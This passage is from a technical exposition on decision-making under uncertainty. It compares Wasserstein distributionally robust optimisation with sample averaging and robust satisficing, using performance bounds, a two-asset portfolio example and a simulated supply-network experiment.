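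It is less clear that the set leads to better decisions. If the set contains P, the training average plus ε is a valid bound for every decision, including the one chosen by sample averaging. The robust cost can be lower than this bound, because there may be no distribution in the set that raises one decision's cost by ε without raising another's by more. But for portfolios without short positions, lowering every return by ε gives a distribution that raises every portfolio's cost by exactly ε. Unless the limit on the second moment excludes this distribution, the robust investor buys the sample-average portfolio. The rate for the excess cost doesn't distinguish the methods either, since the excess cost of sample averaging is at most twice the largest absolute sampling error.

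### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing, the rival method from the discussion of distribution shift, replaces the radius with a target cost τ. Formally, it picks the decision x with the smallest k such that

E_Q[h(x, ξ)] ≤ τ + k · W₁(Q, P_N) for every distribution Q

The user typically sets τ a few per cent above the lowest average training cost, which makes sense only if costs are positive.

Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) prove guarantees for this method in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*. Taking Q = P shows that the out-of-sample cost is at most τ + kr whenever P lies within Wasserstein distance r of the empirical distribution. They also prove a lower bound on J⋆, which is J_SAA − Lr if every cost has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The two bounds form a confidence interval, but r is the containment radius, which shrinks only at the rate N^(−1/m). The upper bound is also no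 lower than the Wasserstein certificate J_N at the same radius, because J_N is the lowest robust cost of any decision and, by the definition of k, the satisficing decision has a robust cost of at most τ + kr.

In their experiments, robust satisficing consistently beat sample averaging when samples were few or the test distribution differed, and its results depended less on the tuning parameter than those of the Wasserstein method. This lower sensitivity has a simple explanation in some problems. Suppose again that two assets have average returns of 1 and 0.8, this time in the recorded data, and that distance is Euclidean. The robust investor holds only the first asset for every radius up to 0.2. Raising the radius to 0.3 cuts that asset's share to 77%, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 only cuts the share from 65% to 57%. With satisficing, the share falls by five percentage points for each 0.01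 of average return the investor gives up, until the split is equal. The investor also knows in advance how much average return on the training data a target gives up.

Wasserstein optimisation and satisficing can lead to the same decision. When the slope-penalty formula is exact, the Wasserstein method minimises the average cost plus ε times the slope, while satisficing minimises the slope subject to a limit τ on the average cost. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on distribution shift, cite a more general result that the two solutions coincide for convex problems when ε and τ are chosen suitably. Any advantage of one method over the other then comes from how easily the user finds a good parameter. In the 2026 paper's simulated supply network, where demand rose after training, satisficing had the lower total cost when initial stock was cheap and the user had greatly underestimated the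 rise. Its advantage shrank as stock became more expensive, and the Wasserstein method did better if the user had overestimated the rise.
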